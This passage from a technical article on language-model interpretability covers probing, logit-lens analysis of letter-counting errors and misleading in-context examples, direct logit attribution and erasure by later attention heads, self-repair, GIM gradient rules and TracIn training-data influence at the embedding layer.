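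Palit and colleagues then compared the features behind the probe's score with those behind the next token. They removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs and measured both outcomes in Gemma-2-2B:

| Concept | Probe score before removal | Score without probe-only features | Next token changed | Score without output-only features | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
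| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

For toxicity, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by more than half without changing any next token. A concept can thus be easy to decode because of features that don't affect the next token.

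The separation is incomplete, however, because removing the features that the two graphs share changed the next token in 17 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the concept. The word that follows a toxic sentence is also not a judgment of its toxicity, and information that leaves this word unchanged could still affect later ones. Letter counting would be a cleaner test because the next token is the answer. If the features that make the count decodable were absent from the graph for the next token, that would be good evidence that the model does not use them to answer.

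### Late layers that favour the wrong count

For the other half of their explanation, Datta and colleagues looked at the end of the model. They applied the logit lens before each attention part and each MLP, so that any change between two neighbouring readouts belongs to the part in between. At each point they measured

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct count)

on about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. They treat a growing gap as suppression of the correct answer.

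The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 percent in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 percent in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but the effect varied widely between prompts. In Qwen, Datta and colleagues attribute 4 percent of suppression to the MLP in the second-to-last layer, 9 percent to the attention heads in the last layer and 8 percent to the last layer's MLP. In LLaMA, nearly all the suppression came from the last MLP, at about 7.5 percent. The larger models and the instruction-trained versions followed much the same pattern.

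These numbers show where the wrong answer becomes more probable than the correct one, but they don't establish that the model suppresses the correct one. The gap must end above zero on every prompt in the sample because the model's final answer is by definition its most probable token. If early readouts give almost no probability to any count, the gap starts near zero and must grow at some layer.

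The gap between a wrong answer and the correct one can also grow without the correct answer becoming less probable. Suppose that before the last layer, the readout for "apple" gives 35 percent to "1" and 30 percent to "2", the correct answer. The last layer could raise "1" to 55 percent and lower "2" to 20 percent, or raise "1" to 65 percent and leave "2" at 30 percent. The gap grows from 5 to 35 points either way, but the correct answer becomes less probable only in the first case.

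If a model nearly always answers 1, a simpler explanation is that its last layers may push "1" whatever the word is. This would hurt the correct answer on "apple" and help it on a word with a single p. The last layers would then be adding a fixed bias that outweighs a weak signal, without responding to the correct count at all. Comparing the same readouts on words whose true count is 1 would help decide between the two explanations, but the published analysis covers only wrong answers.

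Datta and colleagues also copied the outputs of single components from one prompt into another with a different word or letter, and measured how far this restored the preference for the first prompt's count. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, head 4 of layer 32, weakened the preference by around 10 to 15 percent, which is consistent with suppression. No head stood out as carrying letter information to the end of the prompt. They did not test whether removing the late components would make the model output the correct count.

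### Misleading examples in the prompt

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) reports a removal experiment of that kind for a different failure, in a study of prompts whose examples have wrong labels. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled texts, followed by a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or swapped consistently, so that every sports story might be labelled as business. The study covered 14 datasets, with tasks such as sentiment, hate speech and news topics, and 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters.

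GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 falsely labelled examples in its prompt than with 40 correctly labelled ones. But when Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at each layer, accuracy in the early layers was similar for both kinds of prompt. The accuracies diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, after which accuracy on the falsely labelled prompts fell. This layer was between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for all but two datasets, at layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. The readout at layer 16 of GPT-J was more accurate than the full model on all but one dataset.

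Zeroing everything after layer 16 of GPT-J raised accuracy on falsely labelled prompts from 37.4 to 47.7 percent. Zeroing only the late attention heads raised it to 47.6 percent, while zeroing only the late MLPs had almost no effect. On correctly labelled prompts, zeroing all the late layers lowered accuracy slightly, from 65.5 to 64.0 percent. The gain on falsely labelled prompts was much smaller in two other models, at 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 points in GPT-NeoX, and the GPT-NeoX gain is within the margin of error.

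Halawi and colleagues also found five late heads in GPT-J that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and promote those labels. Removing them closed 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on average, while removing five random heads had little effect. They chose the heads using a separate toy dataset, so the result is unlikely to depend on the quirks of any one task.

This evidence is much better than the letter-counting study's evidence for its late components, but the correct answer is mostly in the middle of the model. Accuracy was still rising with depth in the early layers, so a readout from the first third would miss many of the correct answers.

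In one check, replacing the film review labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" meant that stopping early no longer gave better than random accuracy. Before the critical layer, the model probably relies on the ordinary meaning of the label words, and the examples have not yet had much influence. If so, an intermediate layer is more accurate only because the false labels have not yet affected it, and it can do no better than guess when only the examples show what the labels mean.

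Later work found related effects in other models. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens and saw the same decline in models such as BLOOM-560M. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on tasks that can't be solved without the examples. In one task, the model has to infer an arithmetic operation. A single false example among up to eight lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. When false examples turned Qwen3-4B's correct answers on this task into wrong ones, 81 percent of the wrong answers followed the false operation.

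Probes in these models detected both the correct and the false rule, most prominently in early-to-middle layers. The logit lens gave almost no probability to either until late layers. A researcher who had probed only for the correct rule might have concluded that the model represented the correct answer until the last layers lost it, because that probe would not have shown that the false rule was present just as early.

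Jiao and colleagues also traced part of the error in this task to early-to-middle attention heads that give too much weight to certain positions in the prompt. Late heads then reduced support for the correct rule. Removing a few of these heads improved performance by more than 10 percent, and removing the earlier ones weakened the late heads' contribution to the false rule.

### What would explain a wrong answer

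An early layer can reliably indicate what a model has represented but be of little use for predicting its output. Probing Qwen2.5-3B at the word "apple" is a sensible way to learn whether the model has information about the word's spelling, but a poor way to predict that the model will answer 1. Probing there also cannot explain that answer, because the early state at "apple" would look the same if the model had answered 2.

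Explaining a wrong answer requires showing both what the early layers hold and what later layers do to it. For letter counting, the explanation must show that spelling information is available at the word, that only part of it reaches the end of the prompt, and that the last layers then favour "1". The probes support the first step, and their lower accuracy at the end of the prompt makes the second plausible. The evidence for the third is mostly a gap that had to appear somewhere.

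Such an explanation can be incomplete even with removal experiments. In GPT-J, setting the late attention heads to zero narrowed the difference between correctly and falsely labelled prompts from 28.1 to 16.9 points, so more than half of it remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeros pushed the model into states it never normally enters. They propose replacing a head's output with its average value instead of zero.

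Holding the last MLP's output at its average over many prompts would also help explain errors in letter counting. If Qwen2.5-3B then answered 2 for the p's in "apple" and still answered 1 for the l, the correct count must have been available at the end of the prompt, and the MLP's response must have been keeping it out of the output. If the answers stayed as unrelated to the word as before, the count more likely never reached the end of the prompt in a form the output step could use.

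## An early attention head whose output is later erased

The letter-counting study credited late components by comparing the readouts before and after each one. Researchers can also credit any component, early or late, by measuring how far its own output points towards the answer. This can give a badly wrong result for an early component, because later layers may remove what it added before the model reaches the output step.

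### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution computes how much a single component contributes directly to a logit, the score that the output step gives to a vocabulary entry. A component can be an attention head, several of which run in parallel in each layer. For a choice between "bottom" and "top", the method projects what a head added to the stream onto the difference between the two output vectors, with the normalisation scale fixed as before. A single run of the model is enough to score every component. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further divides each head's contribution by the position the head took its information from, then adds up the pieces to compare how much two parts of a prompt contribute to the next token.

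Janiak, Rager and colleagues point out in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) that the method assumes continuity, meaning that whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there until the end. The two-layer model broke this assumption because layer 2 cancelled what layer 1 had added. When this happens, the contributions still add up to the right score, but the early one is misleading on its own.

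### Head 2 of layer 0

Janiak and colleagues found a real case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers, numbered from 0, and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Its training data was 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To follow what becomes of a head's output b, they measured how much of it a later vector a still contains:

projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|².

If b = (2, 0), a stream of (2, 3) has a ratio of 4/4 = 1, so all of b is present. If a later head adds (−1.8, 1), the stream becomes (0.2, 4) and the ratio falls to 0.1. The formula gives −0.9 for the later head's output alone, so that head removed 90 percent of b.

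Across 300 random samples of the model's training data, the ratio for head 2 of layer 0 rose to about 1 when the head added its output and stayed there through the end of layer 1. It fell to 0.12 after the attention part of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently added vectors pointing the opposite way, and together they removed a median of 90.7 percent of the early head's output. In a quarter of cases they overshot, removing more than 112.8 percent.

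Janiak and colleagues tested whether the erasing heads respond to the early head's output, since opposite vectors could also be a coincidence or arise because the early head and the erasing heads both respond to something earlier. They subtracted the early head's output from the values that the erasing heads read (the information an attention head copies from other positions) and changed nothing else. The ratio after layer 2's attention was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the erasing heads respond to the early head's output, mostly through this path. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, so other components also take part.

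The early head may still be useful, because its output stays in the residual stream for all of layer 1, where other components can read it. Janiak and colleagues include such reading in their definition of erasure. They don't identify what the model uses this head for, but if the head matters, it is probably because those components read its output.

### High credit for the same output every time

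If the erasing heads always added −0.9 times the early head's output, b, their direct contribution would be −0.9 times the early head's for every pair of tokens, and the two would have a correlation of −1. Janiak and colleagues measured both contributions on 30 random samples, comparing the model's top two predictions at every position. They counted only the part of the erasing heads' output that depends on reading the early head. The correlation was −0.702 and the slope was −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 percent of the early head's direct contribution.

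A correlation of −0.702 is strong, but it accounts for only about half of the variation. Some of the rest must arise because the amount of erasure varies by position. The erasing heads may also add something besides the negative of b when they read it, which would affect some pairs of tokens more than others.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for tokens whose output vectors line up with what the early head adds, and built a prompt for each in which the model correctly ranks that token first:

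| Prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition that stops after "def" | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

Direct logit attribution gives the early head significant credit on all four prompts. But that credit did not change when the researchers tried 300 unrelated texts in place of the head's input. If the head had used the cupboard to predict "bottom", it would have favoured "bottom" less when given unrelated text. The contributions of four other heads with high credit on the same prompts did change a lot when their inputs changed.

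The head apparently adds about the same vector regardless of its input, at least in these four directions. This may be why the vector is so easy to erase. The erasing heads take their values from other positions, so they can cancel the vector at one position only if the vectors at those other positions are similar.

The four prompts alone don't demonstrate erasure. A head that always added the same vector, with nothing to cancel it, would also get the same credit on every prompt, and it really would raise the score of "bottom" each time. The case against the early head therefore depends on both the prompts and the projection ratios. A more direct test would be to remove the head and check whether the gap between "bottom" and "top" shrinks from 1.07, but the published test measures only direct contributions.

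Janiak and colleagues recommend varying the prompts, especially the correct next token. If a head always favors "bottom" over "top" by 0.5, it is credited with +0.5 when "bottom" is correct and −0.5 when "top" is correct, so the credit averages out. They also recommend activation patching, which copies a component's output from one prompt into another. This measures the component's total effect, including how the erasing heads respond.

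### Erasure in larger models

The study covers one head in GELU-4L, a tiny model. Nobody has traced an individual early head this closely in the larger models discussed here, but there is evidence that their layers also remove earlier outputs.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what different layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tends to oppose that of the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs typically ranged from −0.3 to −0.15, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. OLMo 7B learned it during training, as it was absent after 5 percent of training and had begun to appear by 21 percent.

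When two layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 gives a projection ratio of −0.2, so the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added, far less than the 90.7 percent in GELU-4L. However, the removal is uneven. Patrawala and colleagues computed how a layer responds to small changes along the directions the previous layer had written to most strongly. Many responses were close to −1, which is complete reversal, and others were around 0.5, which is reinforcement, so some of what an early layer adds disappears entirely one layer later.

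They also showed that the later layer responds to the earlier one. Scaling up a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, almost linearly. They suggest that one layer adds several interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

Only the GPT-2 and Phi families didn't show the effect. Erasure could still occur in them, because comparing whole neighbouring layers could easily miss a single head whose output disappears two layers later, as happens in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model.

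In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used ten maths problems to measure the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layers mostly added new content or reinforced existing content. The remaining layers in the first half tended to oppose the stream, and around the middle the cosine changed from negative to positive. They note that a layer that erases one thing and writes another gets a single cosine for both, so the measure can hide new content.

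In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added vectors to a 12-layer model and measured how much of their direction was left at the output step. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. Across 18 models, Oskin also found that the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Because of this cancellation, a large direct contribution from one component means little unless we know what offsets it.

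### When removal understates a component

Activation patching has a problem of its own, because later components may make up for the one that researchers replace, as McGrath and colleagues saw with whole layers. The name for this is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution.

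If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's contribution on another, where the model did better without the head.

Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller scale and all the remaining contributions grow. With S and S′ as the scales before and after removal,

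change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct contribution.

If a logit is 10, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and removing the head multiplies the scale by 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2 percent change in scale therefore offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they call the figure directional rather than precise.

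Their formula works best for late heads. For early components, whose effect is mostly indirect, it gives a large negative number whether or not any repair took place. Patrawala and colleagues provide the best evidence here of early repair. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that output and began to supply some of it. This effect was strongest in earlier layers. They caution that such an input is unlike any the model receives in normal use.

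As with the two-layer model, a small drop can reflect either cancellation or a backup. Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure has an early component that adds 1 to a logit and a later one that responds with −0.7. A backup, by contrast, adds nothing until the early component is gone and then adds 0.7:

| | Early component | Later component, intact model | Later component after removal | Drop in the logit |
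|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Backup | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

When a later component erases part of the early component's output, the drop of 0.3 after removal accurately measures what the early component achieved, and its direct contribution of 1 is an overstatement. When a backup component compensates for the removal instead, the early component did supply the full 1, so the drop of 0.3 is too low. Calling both cases self-repair obscures this difference, which determines whether to trust the direct contribution or the drop after removal.

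Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later units that look like backups were usually opposing the signal all along. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true or false. The researchers changed these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to the value for the opposite statement, rather than deleting the neurons. The contributions of 68 of 81 later units followed roughly a straight line, without the jump expected from a backup that switches on when the signal fails, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. The contribution of one such neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the signal weakened and then reversed. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response, perhaps because changing a neuron's value shortens the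 stream less than removing a whole head does.

If this holds generally, removing a component is a more trustworthy test than reports of repair suggest, because most of the compensation would come from later components no longer erasing its output. However, the finding rests on a single task and on units chosen because their output vectors favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The neurons that Ahmad and colleagues manipulated were also all past the middle of their models, so the result may not carry over to early layers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a way to look for backups in any layer by measuring every component's effect twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed. A component whose effect grows after the removal is a candidate backup.

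### GIM: changing the backward pass

Gradients include the reactions of later layers, so in the erasure example the gradient gives the early component 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. But in *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) found a form of self-repair inside attention that misleads gradients too. A head uses the softmax function to convert its attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three positions are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values there are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we remove the first position's score, its weight moves to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if we remove both scores.

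The gradient has the same blind spot. If s(j) is the weight on position j and g(j) is how much its value would help the output, the gradient at the attention score is

s(j) · (g(j) − average of g, weighted by s).

In the example, g is 1 at both positions that receive weight, so the average is 1 and the gradient with respect to the scores is zero. Everything earlier in the model that helped produce those scores gets too little credit. This problem can affect an early layer's gradient at every later attention part.

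GIM, short for gradient interaction modifications, leaves the model's output alone and changes three rules in the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention weights at a softmax temperature of 2, which spreads them more evenly.
- It treats the normalisation scale as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed quantities, such as attention weights and values.

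The first rule addresses the redundancy. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the normal weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the gradient at the first score is about 0.005. At temperature 2, the weights become about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the same formula gives about 0.03.

Edin and colleagues use an example from Judea Pearl to justify giving more credit to a component whose removal changes nothing. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and both are responsible for his death even though he would have died if only one had fired. By the same reasoning, Edin and colleagues give no credit to a true backup, which does nothing until something else fails. That seems right for explaining the output a model actually produced, but predicting whether a behaviour would survive the loss of a component requires counting the backups too.

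They tested GIM on seven models and six datasets with two variants of the deletion test. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as one replaces the highest-ranked tokens with spaces, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when one starts with the lowest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. Because both tests remove tokens cumulatively, they can detect redundant pairs that would look irrelevant one at a time. These are some of the results on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second:

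| Method | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 / 0.56 | 0.46 / 0.71 | 0.43 / 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.03 / 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.61 / 0.23 |
| GIM | 0.62 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.31 |

GIM scored best on most combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over AttnLRP, an earlier method with its own backward rules for transformers, was often small, and AttnLRP sometimes scored higher. When Edin and colleagues ranked each layer's hidden states separately, instead of ranking input tokens, GIM was clearly ahead in early layers, while integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late layers. This fits the idea that distortions build up as the gradient travels back through the layers.

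It doesn't prove that idea, as Edin and colleagues acknowledge, because changing the temperature also affects the gradient in other ways that could explain the improvement. The second and third rules already brought a substantial gain without the temperature change. Adding it helped most models further but sometimes hurt Qwen-2.5 1.5B, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

GIM could also bring back some of the error that comes from using direct contributions. If an erasing head adds −0.9 for every unit that reaches its values, as the heads in GELU-4L roughly do, the ordinary gradient with fixed attention weights gives the early head 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. GIM halves the path through the values but not the direct path, so it gives 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Edin and colleagues did not test GELU-4L, but doing so would be easy.

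In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) independently tested GIM on a public benchmark for finding the components behind a model's answers. Their own method, which learns its scores by training, significantly outperformed every other method they tested, including GIM. This is not surprising, because their method is trained to preserve the right answer while many components are replaced at once, which is close to what the benchmark measures. The benchmark ranks components from all layers together, so the results don't show whether GIM keeps its advantage in the early layers.

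## Tracing training examples through the embedding layer

Gradients can also connect an output to the data a model learned from. Suppose a model labels a harmless comment as toxic. Its developers may want to know which training comments led to this, because some may have the wrong label. Training-data influence is an estimate of how much one training example changed the model's behaviour on one test example. Here, a test example is any example whose prediction somebody wants to explain.

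Researchers usually estimate a training example's influence from gradients, rather than by leaving the example out, retraining the model and comparing the predictions. Retraining is less common because it takes a full training run for every example and can mislead when the data contain copies. Deleting one of two identical comments may change nothing, even if the two together determined the verdict.

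### TracIn

One such method is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Suppose each training step uses one training example. After each step, the ideal version of TracIn records how far the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, has fallen on the test example. The influence of a training example is the sum of these falls over all the steps that used it. The influences of all training examples therefore add up to the total fall in the test example's loss between the untrained model and the trained one. Integrated gradients has the same kind of guarantee, with the baseline in place of the untrained model.

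Nobody can record these falls for a test example that turns up only after training, so TracIn estimates them. A step of gradient descent on the training example x changes the weights by −η × ∇loss(x), where η is the learning rate, or step size. If the step is small, the loss on the test example x′ changes by roughly the dot product of its own gradient with this change in the weights, so

fall in loss(x′) ≈ η × (∇loss(x) · ∇loss(x′)).

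Suppose a model has two weights and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. If the training example's gradient is (2, −1) and the test example's is (3, 1), their dot product is 5, so a gradient step on the training example lowers the test loss by about 0.5. If the training example's gradient is instead (−1, 1), the dot product is −2 and the step raises the test loss by about 0.2.

Adding this up over every step would mean replaying the whole training run. In practice, TracIn uses a few checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from different points in training, and computes

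TracIn(x, x′) = Σ η(c) × (∇loss(x) · ∇loss(x′)),

where the sum runs over the checkpoints c and both gradients use the weights at c. Training examples with a positive score are proponents of the test example, because they lowered its loss. Those with a negative score are opponents.

The small-step approximation worked well on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, where the estimated and actual changes in loss at single steps had a correlation of 0.978. Other simplifications are more of a concern. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that real training uses batches because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. Garima and colleagues handle this by crediting each example with its own term in the batch's average gradient. Barez and colleagues warn that using gradients from only a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

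### Why researchers use a single layer

A gradient has one number for every weight. BERT-Base, a language model with 12 layers, has about 110 million weights, and the MNLI dataset has 433,000 examples. Storing all the gradients for one checkpoint would take about 48 trillion numbers, or 190 terabytes at four bytes each. If the gradients weren't stored, all 433,000 would have to be recomputed for every new test example.

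The dot product over all weights is the sum of the dot products for the separate layers, so the shortcut that takes the least compute is to keep only one layer's term. The scores then no longer add up to the fall in the loss, and that layer's term serves as a proxy for the whole model's. Garima and colleagues also describe random projection, which compresses each gradient into a short vector while preserving dot products on average.

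Researchers have mostly used the last layer, which is small and has gradients that are easy to compute. Garima and colleagues used it for a 56-layer image classifier after changing the labels of 10 percent of the training images. They ranked the images by self-influence, which is an image's TracIn score with itself. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for two competing methods.

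Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a poor choice for language models. Two of them, Liu and Sundararajan, had also worked on TracIn. At the last layer, for a single checkpoint and leaving out the learning rate, the score is

TracIn-Last(x, x′) = (a · a′) × (g · g′),

where a is the vector that enters the last layer and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output scores. The first factor measures how similar the two examples look to the model just before the output. The vector g is large when the model gets the training example badly wrong, whatever the test example is.

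In a model that detects toxic comments, g affected TracIn-Last scores more than similarity did. The 100 highest-scoring training comments included an average of 49 of the top 100 by g alone, but only 22 of the top 100 by similarity alone. One training comment was among the 20 strongest proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 randomly chosen test comments, so its high rank does little to explain why the model classified any particular comment as it did.

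This also makes the success with mislabelled images less reassuring. Self-influence at the last layer is the squared length of a times the squared length of g, so it is high for any example the model gets badly wrong, as it tends to do with mislabelled examples. The last layer can therefore be good at finding wrong labels but bad at finding the training examples behind one prediction.

### The cancellation ratio

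Yeh and colleagues think the last layer does badly because of cancellation. Some weights receive large gradients from nearly every training example, but these gradients push in opposite directions, so the weights barely move. These weights still add a lot to the influence scores of individual examples.

Their illustration is a linear model with a bias, a constant added to every output. In a version with two training examples, let the output be w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The first example has x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and a target of 1, while the second has x1 = 0, x2 = 1 and a target of −1. The weights and bias start at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The first example's gradient is −1 for both w1 and b, and the second's is 1 for both w2 and b. With a learning rate of 1 and both examples in the same step, w1 moves to 1, w2 moves to −1 and both predictions are right. The bias stays at 0 because its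 two gradients cancel. The dot product of the two examples' gradients is still −1, all of it from the bias, so TracIn would score the examples as opponents although they share no feature.

To measure this effect for a group of weights W, Yeh and colleagues define the cancellation ratio

C(W) = Σ G(c) / Σ Δ(c).

Both sums are over the checkpoints. G(c) is the learning rate times the sum of the lengths of all the training examples' gradients at W, and Δ(c) is the distance W moves before the next checkpoint. In the example, the ratio is 1 for w1, the lowest possible for a single step, and infinite for the bias.

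Yeh and colleagues first applied the ratio to a small convolutional network, which slides filters along a text, that sorts news stories from the AG News dataset into four topics. The ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the other weights. In total, the gradients at the biases were about 12 percent larger than those at the other weights, but the biases moved only about a sixth as far. Biases made up just 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embedding layer, yet leaving them out considerably improved the influence scores. The researchers therefore ignored biases from then on.

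Next they compared the layers. For each one, they removed the strongest proponents of a test story according to that layer's scores, retrained the network, and recorded the change in its prediction for the correct topic. They did the same with the strongest opponents. If the scores are good, removing proponents should lower the prediction and removing opponents should raise it.

| | First (embedding) | Second | Third | Last | All layers |
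|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation ratio | 1863 | 2019 | 3126 | 2966 | 2368 |
| Change after removing proponents | −0.077 | −0.075 | 0.012 | −0.016 | −0.065 |
| Change after removing opponents | 0.045 | 0.022 | 0.006 | −0.032 | 0.046 |

The two early layers have lower ratios and better scores than the two late ones. For proponents, the embedding layer did slightly better than all layers together. Yeh and colleagues say that examples "share logic" in late layers, and the gradients support this. The average cosine similarity between two examples' gradients was 0.035 at the first layer, 0.075 at the second, 0.21 at the third and 0.23 at the last.

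The table is weak evidence for the ratio as a general guide to choosing layers, because it covers only four layers of one network. The layers also differ in size, from 3.2 million weights in the embedding layer to 6,400 in the second and 440 in the last. A longer gradient can distinguish examples more finely, so the early layers could have done better for that reason alone. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) later challenged both the ratio and the preference for the embedding layer in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, and the next section covers their tests.

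### From embedding gradients to shared words

For any one text, nearly all of the embedding layer's gradient is zero, so using this layer can save computation despite its size. In BERT-Base, it has about 23 million weights, far more than the last layer.

If a text doesn't contain the token "parliament", changing that token's row in the embedding table doesn't change the loss on the text, so the gradient for that row is zero. A text with 50 different tokens has a nonzero gradient in at most 50 of the table's rows, which typically number more than 10,000.

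The dot product of two embedding gradients is a sum over rows. A row adds something only if both gradients are nonzero there, which requires its token to occur in both texts. For a single checkpoint, and again without the learning rate, the score becomes

TracIn-WE(x, x′) = Σ ∇w loss(x) · ∇w loss(x′),

where the sum runs over the tokens w that occur in both x and x′, and ∇w is the gradient at the row for w. WE stands for word embedding. Yeh and colleagues print the formula with a minus sign in front, but the scores in their examples follow the convention used here, in which proponents are positive. They put the usual overlap between two texts at fewer than five words.

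A shorter variant keeps only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text. This saves storage and prevents unimportant words from building up a high score through repetition.

For the small convolutional network, comparing one training example with one test example took 0.0004 seconds at the embedding layer and 0.000008 seconds at the last layer. Comparing each test example with 50,000 training examples would take 20 seconds at the embedding layer and 0.4 seconds at the last layer. Influence functions, an older method that also needs second derivatives of the loss, took about 0.1 seconds per comparison at the second layer, or well over an hour for 50,000 training examples.

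The score is a sum over words, so it also shows which words connect two examples. One training comment in the toxicity data, labeled non-toxic, accuses somebody of being too lazy to fix tags and adds "end it". Its score with a toxic test comment that calls someone too lazy to remember anything is −9.2, of which "lazy" accounts for −7.6. Its score with a second toxic test comment, which mentions the "lazy days of summer" and then advises the reader to end their life, is −3.45, with −3.12 from "end" and only −0.25 from "lazy". The training comment is an opponent in both cases, which makes sense because the model learned from its label to treat such language as harmless.

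### Three comparisons of the word "not"

A word's gradient depends on the whole text around it, because the gradient passes back through every later layer. The formula therefore captures more than the simple word matching it resembles. For example, the row for "not" is the same vector in every sentence, but the gradient at that row depends on how the later layers process "not" in each one.

Yeh and colleagues demonstrate this on MNLI, a dataset in which a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote four sentence pairs that contain "not" once each and compared the first with the other three:

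| Compared with "I think he is very annoying. I do not like him." (follows) | Label | Similarity of the gradients at "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "I think reading is very boring. I do not like to read." | follows | 0.34 |
| "I think reading is very boring. I do not hate burying myself in books." | contradicts | −0.12 |
| A woman who "not only" played the piano before she could speak but also learned to compose started making music very long ago | follows | −0.05 |

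The gradients give "not" a clearly positive value when it negates a verb and the labels agree, a negative value when it negates a verb but the labels differ, and a value close to zero in the third comparison, where "not only" doesn't negate anything. Word matching would treat "not" the same way in all three comparisons. The word was about equally important to the model's prediction in all four pairs, so the differences in value don't arise simply because the model ignored it in some of them.

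These four invented examples illustrate how the gradient for the embedding of "apple" in the letter-counting study could depend on the question, even though the embedding is the same for every question. They can't show how often this happens in real data.

### Removing examples and retraining

The main test repeats the removal experiment on transformers. For each test example, Yeh and colleagues removed between 10 and 100 of its strongest proponents or opponents, retrained ten times, and averaged the change in the prediction for the correct class. For MNLI they removed between 20 and 5,000, because the training set is larger. The numbers are averages over all removal sizes and test examples, first for removing proponents and then for removing opponents:

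| Task and model | Last layer | Word overlap only | Embedding layer | Embedding layer, top 10 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, BERT-Small | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.099 / 0.151 |
| AG News, BERT-Small | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.166 / 0.130 | −0.174 / 0.131 |
| MNLI, BERT-Base | 0.006 / 0.026 | −0.004 / 0.005 | not tested | −0.198 / 0.169 |
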